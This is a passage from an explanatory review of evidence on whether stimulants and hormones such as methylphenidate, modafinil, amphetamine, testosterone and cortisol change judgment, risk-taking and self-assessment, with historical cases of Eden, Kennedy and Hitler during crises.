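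Participants began filling virtual knapsacks 90 minutes after swallowing the capsule. Each puzzle offered 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, and the aim was to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. For example, the limit might be 10 kilograms, with one item that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 9, and two that weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth 7 each. The obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram, which is the 6-kilogram one. Nothing else then fits, so the knapsack is worth 9. The two lighter items fit together and are worth 14, but finding that solution means leaving out the item that looked best. Twelve items can form 4,096 different sets, so a person needs a systematic approach.

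Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs they packed slightly less valuable knapsacks on average, even though they did more work. The loss was apparently only about 0.3% of the best possible value.

| Drug | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate, 30 mg | 29.1 seconds | 6.1 |
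| Dextroamphetamine, 15 mg | 18.8 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil, 200 mg | 9.1 seconds (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

Participants worked on puzzles in which each move put an item into a knapsack or took one out. According to Good Morning America, they took about 50% longer on methylphenidate than on the placebo. On the drug, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after the placebo.

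Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of this effort as the average value gained per move, and it fell on all three drugs. Some of the fall comes from the extra moves themselves. Someone who reaches 90% of the best value in 15 moves gains 6% per move, while someone who needs 21 moves gains about 4.3%. But quality also fell on modafinil, which added few moves, so extra moves can't explain all of it. Participants' first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best solution when they were on a drug. They seem to have started less systematically and then spent the extra effort on trying things out.

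This may be why the same drugs sometimes help with other tasks. Bowman and colleagues note that methylphenidate and modafinil have produced mild improvements in tasks where rewards depend partly on chance. Trying many options is a reasonable way to learn which is best in those tasks, whereas random attempts at the knapsack task rarely work.

### Why the best performers lost most

People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Good Morning America reports that participants in the top quarter on the placebo often fell into the bottom quarter on methylphenidate. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs disrupted the strong performers' good method, while weak performers, whose methods were worse to begin with, benefited from spending longer on the puzzle.

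Luck is another possible explanation. Two equally able people might score 12 and 8 on the placebo because one had a good day and the other a bad one. If both then score 10 on a drug, the drug will seem to have hurt the stronger performer and helped the weaker one. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Bowman and colleagues reject this explanation because participants took the capsules in random order, but random order mainly guards against practice effects. Luck can still raise or lower a placebo score in any session.

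A better argument is that luck alone would leave no relationship between people's placebo and drug scores, whereas Bowman and colleagues found negative correlations of −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) But if the figures use each person's change from placebo instead of their drug score, luck would produce a negative correlation too.

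The differences between individuals are also hard to explain by how the drugs act in the brain. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Modafinil works less like either of them, but its effects varied between people in much the same way as dextroamphetamine's.

To avoid the problem of luck, Ilieva and colleagues first tested people without any capsule and used those scores to divide them into stronger and weaker halves. Amphetamine helped the weaker half significantly more on two of 13 measures, recalling a list of words and finding a simple shape hidden in a complex design. A third measure, a test of abstract reasoning, pointed the same way. Two significant results in 13 tests could be chance, but the hidden-shape result repeated an earlier finding by the same laboratory. Strong performers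 probably benefit less from these drugs, but the more dramatic claim that a drug turns the best performers into the worst rests on one experiment with 40 people.

### Simple tests and lost sleep

On simpler tests, the drugs sometimes help a little. In *Cognitive enhancing effects of modafinil in healthy volunteers*, sixty young men took 100 or 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. Those on modafinil repeated longer strings of digits, recognised patterns better, planned better and were quicker to cancel an action they had already started. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* reports that the same doses made people slower on some tests, including one of decision-making. If they were slower because they were more cautious, modafinil would be a poor choice for someone who wants to hesitate less.

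Reviews disagree about how much modafinil helps rested people. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that it consistently improves attention, but cites a review of 31 randomised trials that found no significant change in memory. It also reports that the benefits are strongest in demanding tasks, which the knapsack results contradict. It adds that the drug may impair creative and flexible thinking. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a recent review that concluded modafinil has no benefit for thinking.

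*The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the clearest gains from amphetamine and methylphenidate are in remembering things after a delay. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine against a placebo and found only a few positive effects, all rather small and limited to particular abilities.

Ilieva and colleagues gave 46 adults aged 21 to 30 a 20-milligram dose of mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall) and, on other days, a placebo. Participants had slept about seven hours before the sessions. On average, amphetamine made no significant difference to their performance on tests of memory, self-control, creativity, and reasoning, or on questions from the SAT, an American college admissions exam.

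The trial had a 95% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5 on any one test. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. Ilieva and colleagues suggest that real but small effects would also explain the mixed results of earlier research. When the true effect is small, a small trial can reach statistical significance only if luck inflates the measured effect. If researchers don't publish the trials that miss significance, the published ones make the drugs look stronger than they are.

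*Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* describes a systematic review in which modafinil improved wakefulness, memory and planning much more in sleep-deprived people than in rested ones. Repeated doses did not prevent mental performance from declining as sleep loss continued. An official on the second night of a crisis has much more lost ability to recover than a rested student does.

### Fifteen-minute chess

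Chess is a more realistic test because it requires memory and planning, and because players compete. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017) was a double-blind crossover trial in which 39 male players played 15-minute games against a computer program after taking a placebo or two doses of methylphenidate (20 mg each), modafinil (200 mg each) or caffeine (200 mg each).

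Chess players on methylphenidate or modafinil scored better in the games they finished, but they thought for longer and sometimes ran out of time. In *The Drugs That Will Make You Better At Chess*, Dean quotes an outside researcher who saw this as evidence that laboratory gains can carry over to real activities, "though sometimes at the cost of losing on time".

Losing games on time can cancel a drug's benefit. A player who normally scores 50% earns 10 points from 20 games. If a drug makes him lose two of those games on time but raises his score to 55% in the other 18, he earns 9.9 points. Whether the drug helps therefore depends on the time limit. Classical games last four or five hours, according to *Doping in chess*. That gives players more time to think but also more time to get tired, and the drugs work better on tired people. The researchers wanted more drug testing in professional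 chess, according to Mainz University Medical Center, where they ran the trial.

The drugs made people take longer over both chess and the knapsack puzzles, but the extra time seems to have helped only in chess. The four-minute limit on the knapsack puzzles doesn't explain the difference, since participants reached it in only about 1% of attempts. Experienced chess players may have used the time better because they already had reliable ways of analysing a position, whereas the knapsack task was probably new to most participants. If so, a drug that makes people persist would help experts on familiar problems more than leaders facing a new kind of crisis.

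### Gambling and risk

Campbell-Meiklejohn, Simonsen and colleagues (2012), in *In for a Penny, in for a Pound*, tested whether methylphenidate makes healthy people gamble more. Their experiment had 40 participants, according to Cole (2012), in *Ritalin Increases Risk-Taking in Women*. According to Science News Explores, in *Risk-taking linked to Ritalin*, players soon lost some pretend money and then had to choose between accepting the loss and playing double or nothing. The player who did best overall would win real money. The researchers had secretly rigged the game so that nobody could recover a loss.

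A player who has lost 10 can quit and lose 10 for certain, or play on. If she believes the odds are even, she expects playing on to end in a loss of either 20 or nothing, which also averages 10. If she loses again, she must choose between a certain loss of 20 and a gamble on losing 40 or nothing. As far as she knows, playing on is no worse on average, but the possible loss keeps doubling. High stakes put most people off, but less so after methylphenidate, so the drug seems to have weakened their risk aversion.

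Persistence may also explain the continued betting. People on methylphenidate also worked longer on the knapsack puzzles, where they had no money at stake, so the drug may make it easier to carry on with any task, including betting. In a commander, reduced fear of loss might lead to a bold new attack, whereas persistence might only prolong a failing one.

Other evidence on methylphenidate is mixed. In *SK609, a novel dopamine D3 receptor agonist and norepinephrine transporter blocker*, 15 rats received the drug before choosing between a safe reward and a larger, uncertain one. Rats on the higher dose gambled more often when the odds of winning were 25% or lower. But *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* found that, among about 100 people, the drug did not make participants persist with a choice that was no longer rewarded. *Gamblers go all-in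 on Ritalin*, in Science News, reports that the drug makes decisions about risk more normal in people with ADHD. *Shifting uncertainty intolerance* (Mandali, Sethi and colleagues, 2021) also describes earlier reports on methylphenidate and risk as mixed.

The gambling result needs repeating with more people and real losses. Cole and Science News Explores both describe the bolder gamblers as women, so the result may not apply to men. Modafinil may not have this effect, as one group of researchers found that it made no difference to how healthy volunteers did on a standard gambling test.

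### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing how sure people are of their answers with how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure on average but answers 70% of questions correctly is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) used this approach with people who stayed awake and worked for 64 hours. Participants judged images and did mental arithmetic after taking 300 milligrams of modafinil, 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine or a placebo. People on the placebo performed worse as they grew tired, but they noticed and lowered their estimates of how well they were doing. People on dextroamphetamine also judged themselves accurately. People on modafinil overestimated their performance, especially two to four hours after a dose. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (Pigeau, Naitoh and colleagues,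 1995) appears to describe the same experiment, with 41 military subjects. If they were split evenly, each of the three groups had only about 14 people.

Modafinil did improve these people's performance on the tasks, but they were also too sure of themselves. For example, a tired officer might get 60 of 100 calculations right and expect 60, but on modafinil get 75 right and expect 90. An officer who expects 60 will ask a colleague to check the work, but may not bother when expecting 90. Whether the drug leads to fewer mistakes overall would depend on whether anybody else is checking.

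*Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008) found something similar. Sixteen people stayed awake overnight on two occasions and drove in a simulator two hours after taking 300 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo. On modafinil they kept to their lane better, but the drug had less effect on their reaction times and on how often they left the road. They also rated their driving more highly, perhaps too highly on short trips. In a recent study, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, sleep-deprived participants tended to think it was safer to fly an aircraft after modafinil than after the placebo. They may have been right, since the drug does keep people alert. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, also reports that modafinil improves sleep-deprived pilots' judgment of risk but could make people overconfident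 in their abilities.

These experiments gave very tired people 300 milligrams of modafinil or similar doses, so they are weaker evidence about a rested office worker who takes 100 or 200. Ilieva and colleagues cite a later experiment by Baranski and others in which people rated their performance somewhat higher on modafinil than on the placebo, but the difference fell short of statistical significance.

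### Do users judge their own improvement correctly?

Doctors noticed during the Second World War that people on amphetamine tended to overrate its effects. Ilieva and colleagues quote a 1947 article on British servicemen, according to which someone who had taken the drug "usually judges the effects more favorably than the experimenter". They also describe a 1964 double-blind trial in which everyone overestimated their score on a calculus test, but people on amphetamine did so by more.

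Their own trial tested whether people believe amphetamine improves their performance. After the tests, participants rated the capsule's effect from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant that it had somewhat improved their performance. The average was 55 for amphetamine and 50 for the placebo, so participants perceived a small benefit from amphetamine although the tests found none. Their ratings of amphetamine also varied almost four times as much as those of the placebo. Amphetamine can raise the heart rate and make people feel more awake, so some participants may have guessed which capsule they had taken and assumed that it worked.

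The people who felt most improved were no more likely than the others to have improved. Across all 11 tests that accompanied the ratings, the correlation between felt and measured improvement was −0.06, or practically zero. It was significant for only one test, which measured the ability to hold back a habitual response, and one such result in 11 could easily be chance. If amphetamine's real effects were tiny, participants had little to notice, so this does not prove that people would miss a large improvement or a large loss. But a rested user who feels sharper on amphetamine learns almost nothing from that feeling about whether the drug is working.

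Users may be judging their results by how hard they worked. People on methylphenidate worked harder in the knapsack experiment, but Bowman and colleagues never told them whether their solutions were the best possible. They could have noticed the extra effort and wrongly concluded that their results were better. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* cites research in which methylphenidate raised students' interest in monotonous work such as mathematical exercises. That motivation may be a real advantage for a student who would otherwise not revise at all, even if the drug doesn't improve the work they do in each hour.

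Whether people can judge a drug's effect on them depends on the drug and on how tired they are, but they generally cannot rely on how improved they feel. Rested people on amphetamine slightly overestimated how well they had done, and tired people on modafinil improved, but less than they thought. The main exception is tired people on dextroamphetamine, who judged themselves accurately. In the doping game, two rivals who both take a useless drug can't tell from their results that it does nothing, and asking themselves whether they feel sharper would not help much either. Students may eventually discover the mistake from their marks, but an executive who makes a few large decisions a year, each under different conditions, may never find out.

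## Testosterone, cortisol and risk among traders and executives

The body makes testosterone, the main male sex hormone, and cortisol, which the adrenal glands release under stress, and it changes the amounts of both during a contest. If these hormones affect judgment, competition could make people bolder or more cautious without anyone deciding to change, whereas beta-blockers and stimulants affect only the people who take them. Competition could also give people a reason to take the hormones as drugs.

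### The London trading floor

John Coates, a former trader, and the Cambridge neuroscientist Joe Herbert looked for such effects in the City of London. For *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (2008), they followed 17 male traders for eight consecutive working days. The traders gave saliva samples and recorded their profit or loss at 11:00 and 16:00, before and after most of the day's trading.

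The 17 traders came from a floor of 260 dealers, four of them women, where pay ranged from £12,000 to more than £5 million, according to Euromoney's *Trading rooms*. The Daily Herald reports that they had no salary or annual bonus and could risk up to $2 billion at a time. Coates said that traders who did not make money had to leave.

Traders had more testosterone on days when they made more than their daily average for the month. On mornings when their testosterone was high, 14 of the 17 traders made more than usual for the rest of the day. Cortisol instead rose with uncertainty, both when a trader's own results varied more and when market prices moved more sharply.

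If each trader had an even chance of doing better than usual, 14 or more of the 17 would do so by luck only about once in 160 tries. But that calculation treats the traders as independent, and men on the same floor tend to have good and bad days together. The study was also short, and according to National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits*, the markets were unusually calm at the time.

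### The winner effect

Coates and Herbert suggested that one win can lead to another. A male athlete's testosterone rises before a contest, then rises further if he wins and falls if he loses, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*. If the extra testosterone makes the winner more confident and more willing to take risks, he may be more likely to win again, which raises his testosterone further. Biologists call this cycle the *winner effect*.

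How far such a loop goes depends on how much of each increase carries over into the next. Suppose a good day leads a trader to raise his bets by 10%, and each rise leads to another half as large. The rises of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on shrink toward zero and add up to 20 percentage points. If each rise were larger than the last, his bets would keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a heavy loss, stopped them.

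Coates and Herbert thought testosterone might inflate market bubbles, and that cortisol made crashes worse by frightening traders out of buying. In *From molecule to market*, Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai (2010) suggested from preliminary evidence that cortisol signals risk and testosterone signals reward.

The winner effect would make the person who is already ahead bolder and the loser more cautious, so a long rivalry could widen the gap between them. In the doping game, by contrast, the underdog has the stronger reason to take a drug.

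### What the trading floor could not show

The link between testosterone and profit has several possible explanations. Some traders may already have made money by 11:00, and their success may have raised their testosterone. Others may have expected a good day, which could have had the same effect, since testosterone also rises before a contest. A good night's sleep might both raise a man's testosterone and improve his trading.

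Profit is also a poor measure of willingness to take risks. If a trader doubles his bets, he will earn twice as much on average if they gain 1% on average, but lose twice as much if they lose 1%. Even if testosterone made both kinds of trader bolder, it would raise average profits only for the one whose bets gain on average.

In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) looked for the same links in a laboratory where 142 people traded shares with each other for real money. Neither hormone predicted who made a profit. Men with more cortisol before the session traded more actively at the start, and prices were less stable in markets where average cortisol was higher, except in all-female markets. These results are correlations, so the next step was to change people's hormones.

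### Raising cortisol

On the trading floor, the men's average daily cortisol had risen by 68% over the eight days as the market became more volatile. Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, tried to produce the same rise in 36 healthy men and women. Each took hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, three times a day for eight days, and a placebo in a separate period. Eight people took a placebo both times, as a check on whether practice alone changed their choices. The drug raised cortisol by 69%.

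On the first and last days of each period, participants chose one gamble from each of 45 pairs, one of which could pay out in real money. The first dose raised cortisol by 235% but made no significant difference to their choices. After a week they were clearly more risk-averse.

A coin toss that pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails illustrates the size of the change. Its *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed sum that someone would accept instead of the toss. Participants' choices fitted a rule in which the value of a payoff is the number of pounds raised to the power r, and a lower r means more risk aversion. On the placebo, r was 0.50, so £100 had a value of 10, and a half chance of it had a value of 5, the same as a certain £25. After a week of extra cortisol, r fell to 0.35 and the certainty equivalent fell to £14.

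The effect is large, but only 28 people took the drug, so luck may have inflated it. If it is real, strain works against the winner effect, and rivals in a long crisis would become more cautious whether or not they wanted to. Kandasamy and colleagues point out that this could be harmful in a market crash, when the economy most needs people willing to buy.

A short burst of cortisol may increase risk-taking. In a double-blind crossover trial by Cueva and colleagues, 34 young men traded simulated shares an hour after taking a single 100-milligram dose of hydrocortisone, and invested 70% more in the riskier shares than on a placebo. Kandasamy and colleagues had found no such effect on the first day of their study, though they used different doses and a different task.

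Other trials do not settle the disagreement. According to the review *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, people in one trial chose riskier gambles after taking 40 milligrams of hydrocortisone, while 50 milligrams of cortisone, a closely related drug, made no difference in a game where players pump up a virtual balloon and lose their money if it bursts. In another trial, 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone made people more cautious when they could only win money.

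### Testosterone and price bubbles

Cueva and colleagues also gave testosterone gel to 41 young men, who then invested 46% more in the riskier shares than on a placebo. Testosterone seemed to work by making them more optimistic about future prices, whereas cortisol seemed to change attitudes to risk. Both results were only just statistically significant.

Nadler, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *The Bull of Wall Street*, tested whether testosterone affects a whole market. They ran 17 trading sessions with 140 men, whose average age was 23. Everyone had received a gel the evening before, which contained testosterone in ten sessions and was a placebo in the other seven. The testosterone gel raised average blood testosterone by 63%, mostly to the upper end of the normal male range.

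Each share paid a dividend of 0 or 18 units, with equal chances, at the end of each of 12 periods, so its expected payout was 9 per period and 108 in all. By the start of the tenth period only three dividends were left, and the share was worth 27. Anyone who then paid 60 for it would lose 33 on average, unless he could sell it for even more. Every trader had a table showing the share's correct value in each period.

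Traders given testosterone offered more for the shares, and prices climbed further above the shares' true value. The *amplitude* of these bubbles, a measure of the largest gap between price and value, was 114% greater than in the placebo sessions, and the bubbles lasted longer. The difference was greatest in the first of three rounds and shrank as the traders gained experience.

The extra boldness could not make the traders richer as a group, because trading only moved cash and shares between them and the dividends did not depend on the price. Any trader who profited from the bubble did so at another's expense.

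The results are less certain than they would be if all the men had traded independently. Traders in the same market react to each other, so the fair comparison is between ten markets and seven, not between 84 men and 56. The sessions also could not show what happens when only some traders take testosterone, which is the situation a trader would face when deciding whether to take it.

### The trial with 1,000 men

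The largest test of these ideas gave them the least support. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,000 Canadian men to testosterone or a placebo. They published their main hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data, which stops researchers from searching the results for something that worked.

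The men chose between gambles, decided whether to be paid for their own output or according to the result of a competition, divided money with strangers, and gave to charity. Testosterone made no detectable difference on any of the nine main measures. Men on testosterone gave a stranger about 4 cents less out of $10, and the share who chose to compete was about 2 percentage points higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

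The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Dreber and colleagues found strong evidence that testosterone did not reduce risk aversion by more than about 0.26 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen man on testosterone would be bolder than a randomly chosen man on the placebo about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if testosterone had no effect.

Many earlier studies were too small to detect effects that size. Those that Dreber and colleagues list as finding effects on such preferences had 24 to 118 participants. If a trial splits 118 people into two equal groups, the measured difference must be at least 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, every significant result in that direction would be more than three times as large as the true effect.

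Flexible analysis raises the risk of false positives in hormone research. Hormone experiments are expensive, so researchers tend to measure many things at once and test whether the drug's effect depends on mood, personality or other hormones. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of a drug that does nothing has a 64% chance of getting at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold. This may help explain why earlier results conflicted. One study found that testosterone made people more generous in a bargaining game, and another found that it made them less generous. *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration* found that testosterone made young men take more risks when a choice was framed positively and fewer when it was framed negatively. The pattern may be real, but it needs to be replicated in a larger group.

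Dreber and colleagues did not repeat any earlier experiment exactly, and the timing of the dose differed between the trials.

| Trial | Men | When they took testosterone | Effect on risk or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and colleagues | 41 | Three doses over 48 hours, the last an hour before | 46% more invested in riskier shares |
| Nadler and colleagues | 140, in 17 markets | Once, the evening before | Bubbles about twice as large |
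| Dreber and colleagues | 1,000 | Once, 30 minutes before | None detected |

The 1,000 men did not trade shares, so the trial did not test whether testosterone makes people too optimistic about prices. The bubble result could therefore still be right. But the simpler claim, that a rise in testosterone makes men willing to take more risks, is now hard to defend. As late as 2018, Herbert wrote in *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* that both hormones have "major actions on financial decision-making", although the evidence for testosterone was already thin.

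The trial also doesn't show what testosterone does to people who take it for months, as a patient with a prescription would. Two other studies give some indication. In one, 200 menopausal women took testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks, and the hormones did not change their economic preferences. The other measured testosterone in the hair of 1,002 people, which reflects a longer period than saliva does, and found that it did not predict how they behaved in games of sharing and trust. The trial doesn't rule out an effect on hostility either. Earlier studies with the same gel reported that it affected aggression and men's tendency to see others as less than human, which might matter more than risk-taking to someone who wanted to become ruthless.

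### Fingers, faces and company results

Researchers can't realistically give chief executives testosterone and measure the effect on their companies, so some have looked for physical signs of the hormone instead. One is the length of the index finger relative to the ring finger, which supposedly reflects how much testosterone a person was exposed to before birth. Cueva and colleagues cite a study that linked this ratio to traders' profits and to how long they stayed in the job.

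Even if that link is real, it would be evidence of selection, because finger lengths don't change in response to competition. Dreber and colleagues also say that other researchers have seriously questioned whether the finger ratio measures prenatal testosterone at all. They cite a study that measured testosterone directly in umbilical cord blood and found that neither the testosterone level nor the finger ratio predicted economic preferences later in life.

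Other studies compare the width of chief executives' faces with their companies' results, on the theory that men with more testosterone have wider faces. For this to work, face width must be linked to testosterone, and testosterone to decisions. Suppose face width and testosterone have a correlation of 0.3. In the trial of 1,000 men, natural testosterone had no clear relationship with risk-taking, and the trial would probably have detected a correlation of 0.12. Even if that correlation were 0.12, together the two links would produce a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036 between face width and risk-taking, which takes about 6,000 people to detect reliably.

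A strong link in a study of a few hundred executives therefore probably has another explanation. Boards may prefer men who look dominant, or successful companies may be able to attract them. A wide face could also change how other people treat an executive without changing how he thinks.

### Who takes testosterone

Claims that people in finance take testosterone to perform better rest mostly on anecdote. Nadler and colleagues write in their paper's summary that some financial professionals do, but don't say how many. Nadler told MEL Magazine that "lots of guys" on Wall Street were taking it "to feel more alpha". The magazine also describes a doctor, Bissoon, who prescribed AndroGel, a testosterone gel, to Wall Street clients. A doctor known for prescribing testosterone sees the men who want it, so his practice can show that such use exists but not that it is common. Clinics and companies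 that sell the drug also benefit if ambitious men believe their rivals are using it.

A reliable estimate of how many executives use testosterone as an enhancement would need a random sample, and preferably a randomised-response survey like those of athletes and surgeons. Prescription records alone would not be enough, because doctors also prescribe testosterone to men whose bodies make too little. A survey would have to distinguish these men from those seeking an enhancement. Among the 140 men in the trading experiment, natural levels ranged from 146 to 1,125 nanograms per decilitre of blood. A man whose treatment raised his level from 200 to 480 would only reach the group's average, whereas one who went from 480 to 790 would be using testosterone as an enhancement.

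Users may also be unable to tell whether the drug is affecting them. In the trading experiment, 49% of the men guessed correctly whether they had received testosterone, about the rate expected by chance. Belief may have some effect of its own. Among the 1,000 men, those who thought they had received testosterone offered slightly less money in a bargaining game, whichever gel they had taken. The evidence for this was weak, and the difference was about a fifth as large as an earlier study had reported. Still, it suggests that a man who takes testosterone expecting to become tougher may act a little tougher because of that expectation.

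## Heads of government on stimulants during crises

A head of government who misjudges a risk can start a war, and several leaders took powerful drugs while facing a foreign rival. David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary in the 1970s, studied many of these cases, and his book *In Sickness and in Power* (2008) includes detailed histories of Anthony Eden and John F. Kennedy. Historians can often work out what a leader took and why, but it is much harder to show that a drug changed a decision, because nobody can rerun the crisis without it.

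### Eden at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which carried much of Europe's oil. Eden, the British prime minister, joined a secret plan in which Israel would attack Egypt and British and French troops would then seize the canal, supposedly to separate the two sides. The landings succeeded militarily, but American pressure on the pound forced Britain to accept a ceasefire, and Eden resigned in January 1957.

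A surgeon damaged Eden's bile duct during a gall bladder operation in 1953, which led to repeated infections. One of them put him in hospital in 1956 with a temperature of 106°F (41°C). His diaries describe nights of pain and poor sleep, and suggest that he consulted doctors at least ten times between the nationalisation and the end of October (Stone-Lee, 2006, *Eden*).

Rumours that Eden was also taking mind-altering drugs circulated for decades. Morris (2006) reported in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* that Owen had found a document by Eden's physician among the family's papers. It confirmed that Eden had a prescription for Drinamyl, a mix of an amphetamine and a barbiturate, which is a type of sedative. The prescription doesn't show how many tablets he took or on which days. Owen suspected that Eden may have taken more than his doctors advised, as patients on such drugs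 often do, but this is a guess based on other patients. Stone-Lee reports that Eden took amphetamines and barbiturates to counteract the side effects of his painkillers.

Owen believes that a healthy Eden would never have contemplated the Suez plan. Malcolm Lader, a professor of clinical pharmacology, told Morris that people on Drinamyl lose their inhibitions and act out of character, and that larger doses can make them paranoid. Some colleagues' memories fit this description. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over Suez, claimed that Eden had shouted down the telephone that he wanted Nasser destroyed. Robert Carr, once Eden's private secretary, found it hard to believe that Eden's health had no decisive influence, at least on how he carried out his policy.

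Eden's biographer D. R. Thorpe disagrees. *The shadows of Suez* (Goodhart, 2003) reports that Thorpe saw the medical records and produced strong evidence that Eden stayed calm and was not dependent on drugs. The Conservative Party's official historian, Lexden, also denies that Eden became dependent, and attributes his occasional outbursts of anger to growing up with a father who had violent rages. If Lexden is right, Eden's shouting is weak evidence of Drinamyl's effects on him.

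Thorpe's evidence rebuts only part of Owen's argument. Someone who takes one tablet before a meeting isn't dependent on it, but the tablet may still affect them. A calm manner is some evidence against paranoia, though, and tired people on dextroamphetamine in Baranski and Pigeau's experiment still judged their own performance accurately. But the participants hadn't also taken a barbiturate, and they weren't recovering from a fever.

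The best argument against Owen is that Eden's choice can be explained without the drug. By mid-October he seemed willing to accept a compromise that the British and Egyptian foreign ministers had negotiated. Carlton argues in *Leadership and Change* that Eden abandoned it because he expected hawks in his Cabinet, led by Harold Macmillan, to resign and call him an appeaser. The Conservative Party's conference was also in a warlike mood that week. A French general suggested the plan with Israel, and Eden's illness and tablets can't explain why the French and Israeli governments chose it. *The Spectator* (1958) had already called it unfair to blame the whole venture on his health when ministers were collectively responsible for it.

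Drinamyl may still have affected how Eden carried out the plan. His former assistant Peter Tapsell thought it too simple to say that illness clouded Eden's judgment. He told Stone-Lee that Eden's mistakes were colluding with Israel and failing to see that the Americans would not accept an attack before their presidential election. Overconfidence might well explain the second mistake, but so might Eden's dislike of the American secretary of state.

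### Kennedy in Vienna

Max Jacobson, a New York doctor whose patients called him "Dr. Feelgood", gave singers, actors and writers injections of vitamins, steroids, animal cells and amphetamines. Kennedy first saw him in September 1960, when the presidential campaign had left Kennedy tired and weak, according to HistoryNet. In May 1961, shortly before a summit in Vienna with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Kennedy hurt his back planting a tree in Canada. He used crutches in private and told aides he didn't want to meet Khrushchev "as a cripple". Jacobson travelled to Europe with him and gave him an injection just before Khrushchev arrived.

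Many of these details come from Jacobson's own memoir, and he liked to boast about treating the president. But his expense accounts show that he spent 36 days with Kennedy between mid-May and mid-October 1961, and Secret Service records show 34 visits to the White House in 1961 and 1962.

The evidence on what the injections contained is weaker. According to Time's *Medicine* (1972), The New York Times stressed when it exposed Jacobson that year that there was no proof Kennedy had received amphetamines. Later writers mostly assume that he did, because Jacobson routinely gave them to famous patients. HistoryNet reports that New York's medical board found Jacobson had bought at least 13.5 kilograms of amphetamines over five years, enough for over 100,000 doses a year. That is no more than about 27 milligrams a dose, not far above the 20 milligrams that Ilieva and colleagues gave their volunteers.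 But an injection acts faster than a capsule, and nobody knows how much amphetamine, if any, Kennedy's injections contained.

The summit went badly. Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat who was there, thought Kennedy was wrong to let Khrushchev draw him into a debate about Marxism and colonialism. Khrushchev left thinking Kennedy was weak, and the historian Michael Beschloss considers this one reason Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba the next year.

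Beschloss nevertheless found no evidence that the injections harmed Kennedy's performance. Another historian, Robert Dallek, thinks Kennedy may have lost an emotional and physical edge as the day went on and the injection wore off. The idea is plausible because amphetamines can leave users depressed when they wear off, but Kennedy had other reasons to struggle. He was in pain, and an invasion of Cuba that he had backed had failed six weeks earlier. According to *Berlin 1961* (Kempe, 2011), another doctor, Janet Travell, was giving him two or three shots a day of procaine, a local anaesthetic. He also took steroids for Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. No record could separate the amphetamine's effect from all of this, and Kempe concludes that historians will never know what that effect was.

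Owen contrasts Kennedy's handling of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961 with his handling of the missile crisis in October 1962, when he rejected air strikes, chose a naval blockade and negotiated a way out. In between, a specialist called Hans Kraus took over the treatment of Kennedy's back, relying more on exercise and less on amphetamines and steroids. Owen thinks Kennedy made better decisions in 1962 because his health had improved.

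Freedman (2011), a historian of war, replies in *Mental states and political decisions* with a simpler explanation of both crises. Kennedy inherited the Bay of Pigs plan soon after taking office and didn't question his military and intelligence advisers closely enough. He learned from this and was far more careful with their advice during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In both crises he was trying to avoid looking weak while also avoiding a wider war. Freedman accepts that Kennedy was in pain and performed poorly in Vienna, but sees no sign that illness led him to make any wild decisions.

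The dates also weaken the case against Jacobson's drugs in particular. After the appointment in September 1960, Kennedy doesn't seem to have seen him again until May 1961, a month after the Bay of Pigs. Jacobson was still visiting in 1962, the year of Kennedy's best-regarded decisions. Pain or steroids might still have affected Kennedy in April 1961, but comparing two crises can't show that, because too much else changed between them.

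### Hitler and his doctor

Theodor Morell, Adolf Hitler's personal physician for most of the Nazi period, left detailed notes of the vitamins, hormones and other preparations he gave him. In July 1943, just before Hitler met Benito Mussolini, Morell injected him with Eukodal, a strong opioid painkiller, for severe stomach trouble. After a bomb injured Hitler in July 1944, another doctor treated his ears and sinuses with cocaine. The evidence that Hitler regularly took amphetamines is weaker and rests partly on suspicions about what was in his vitamin preparations.

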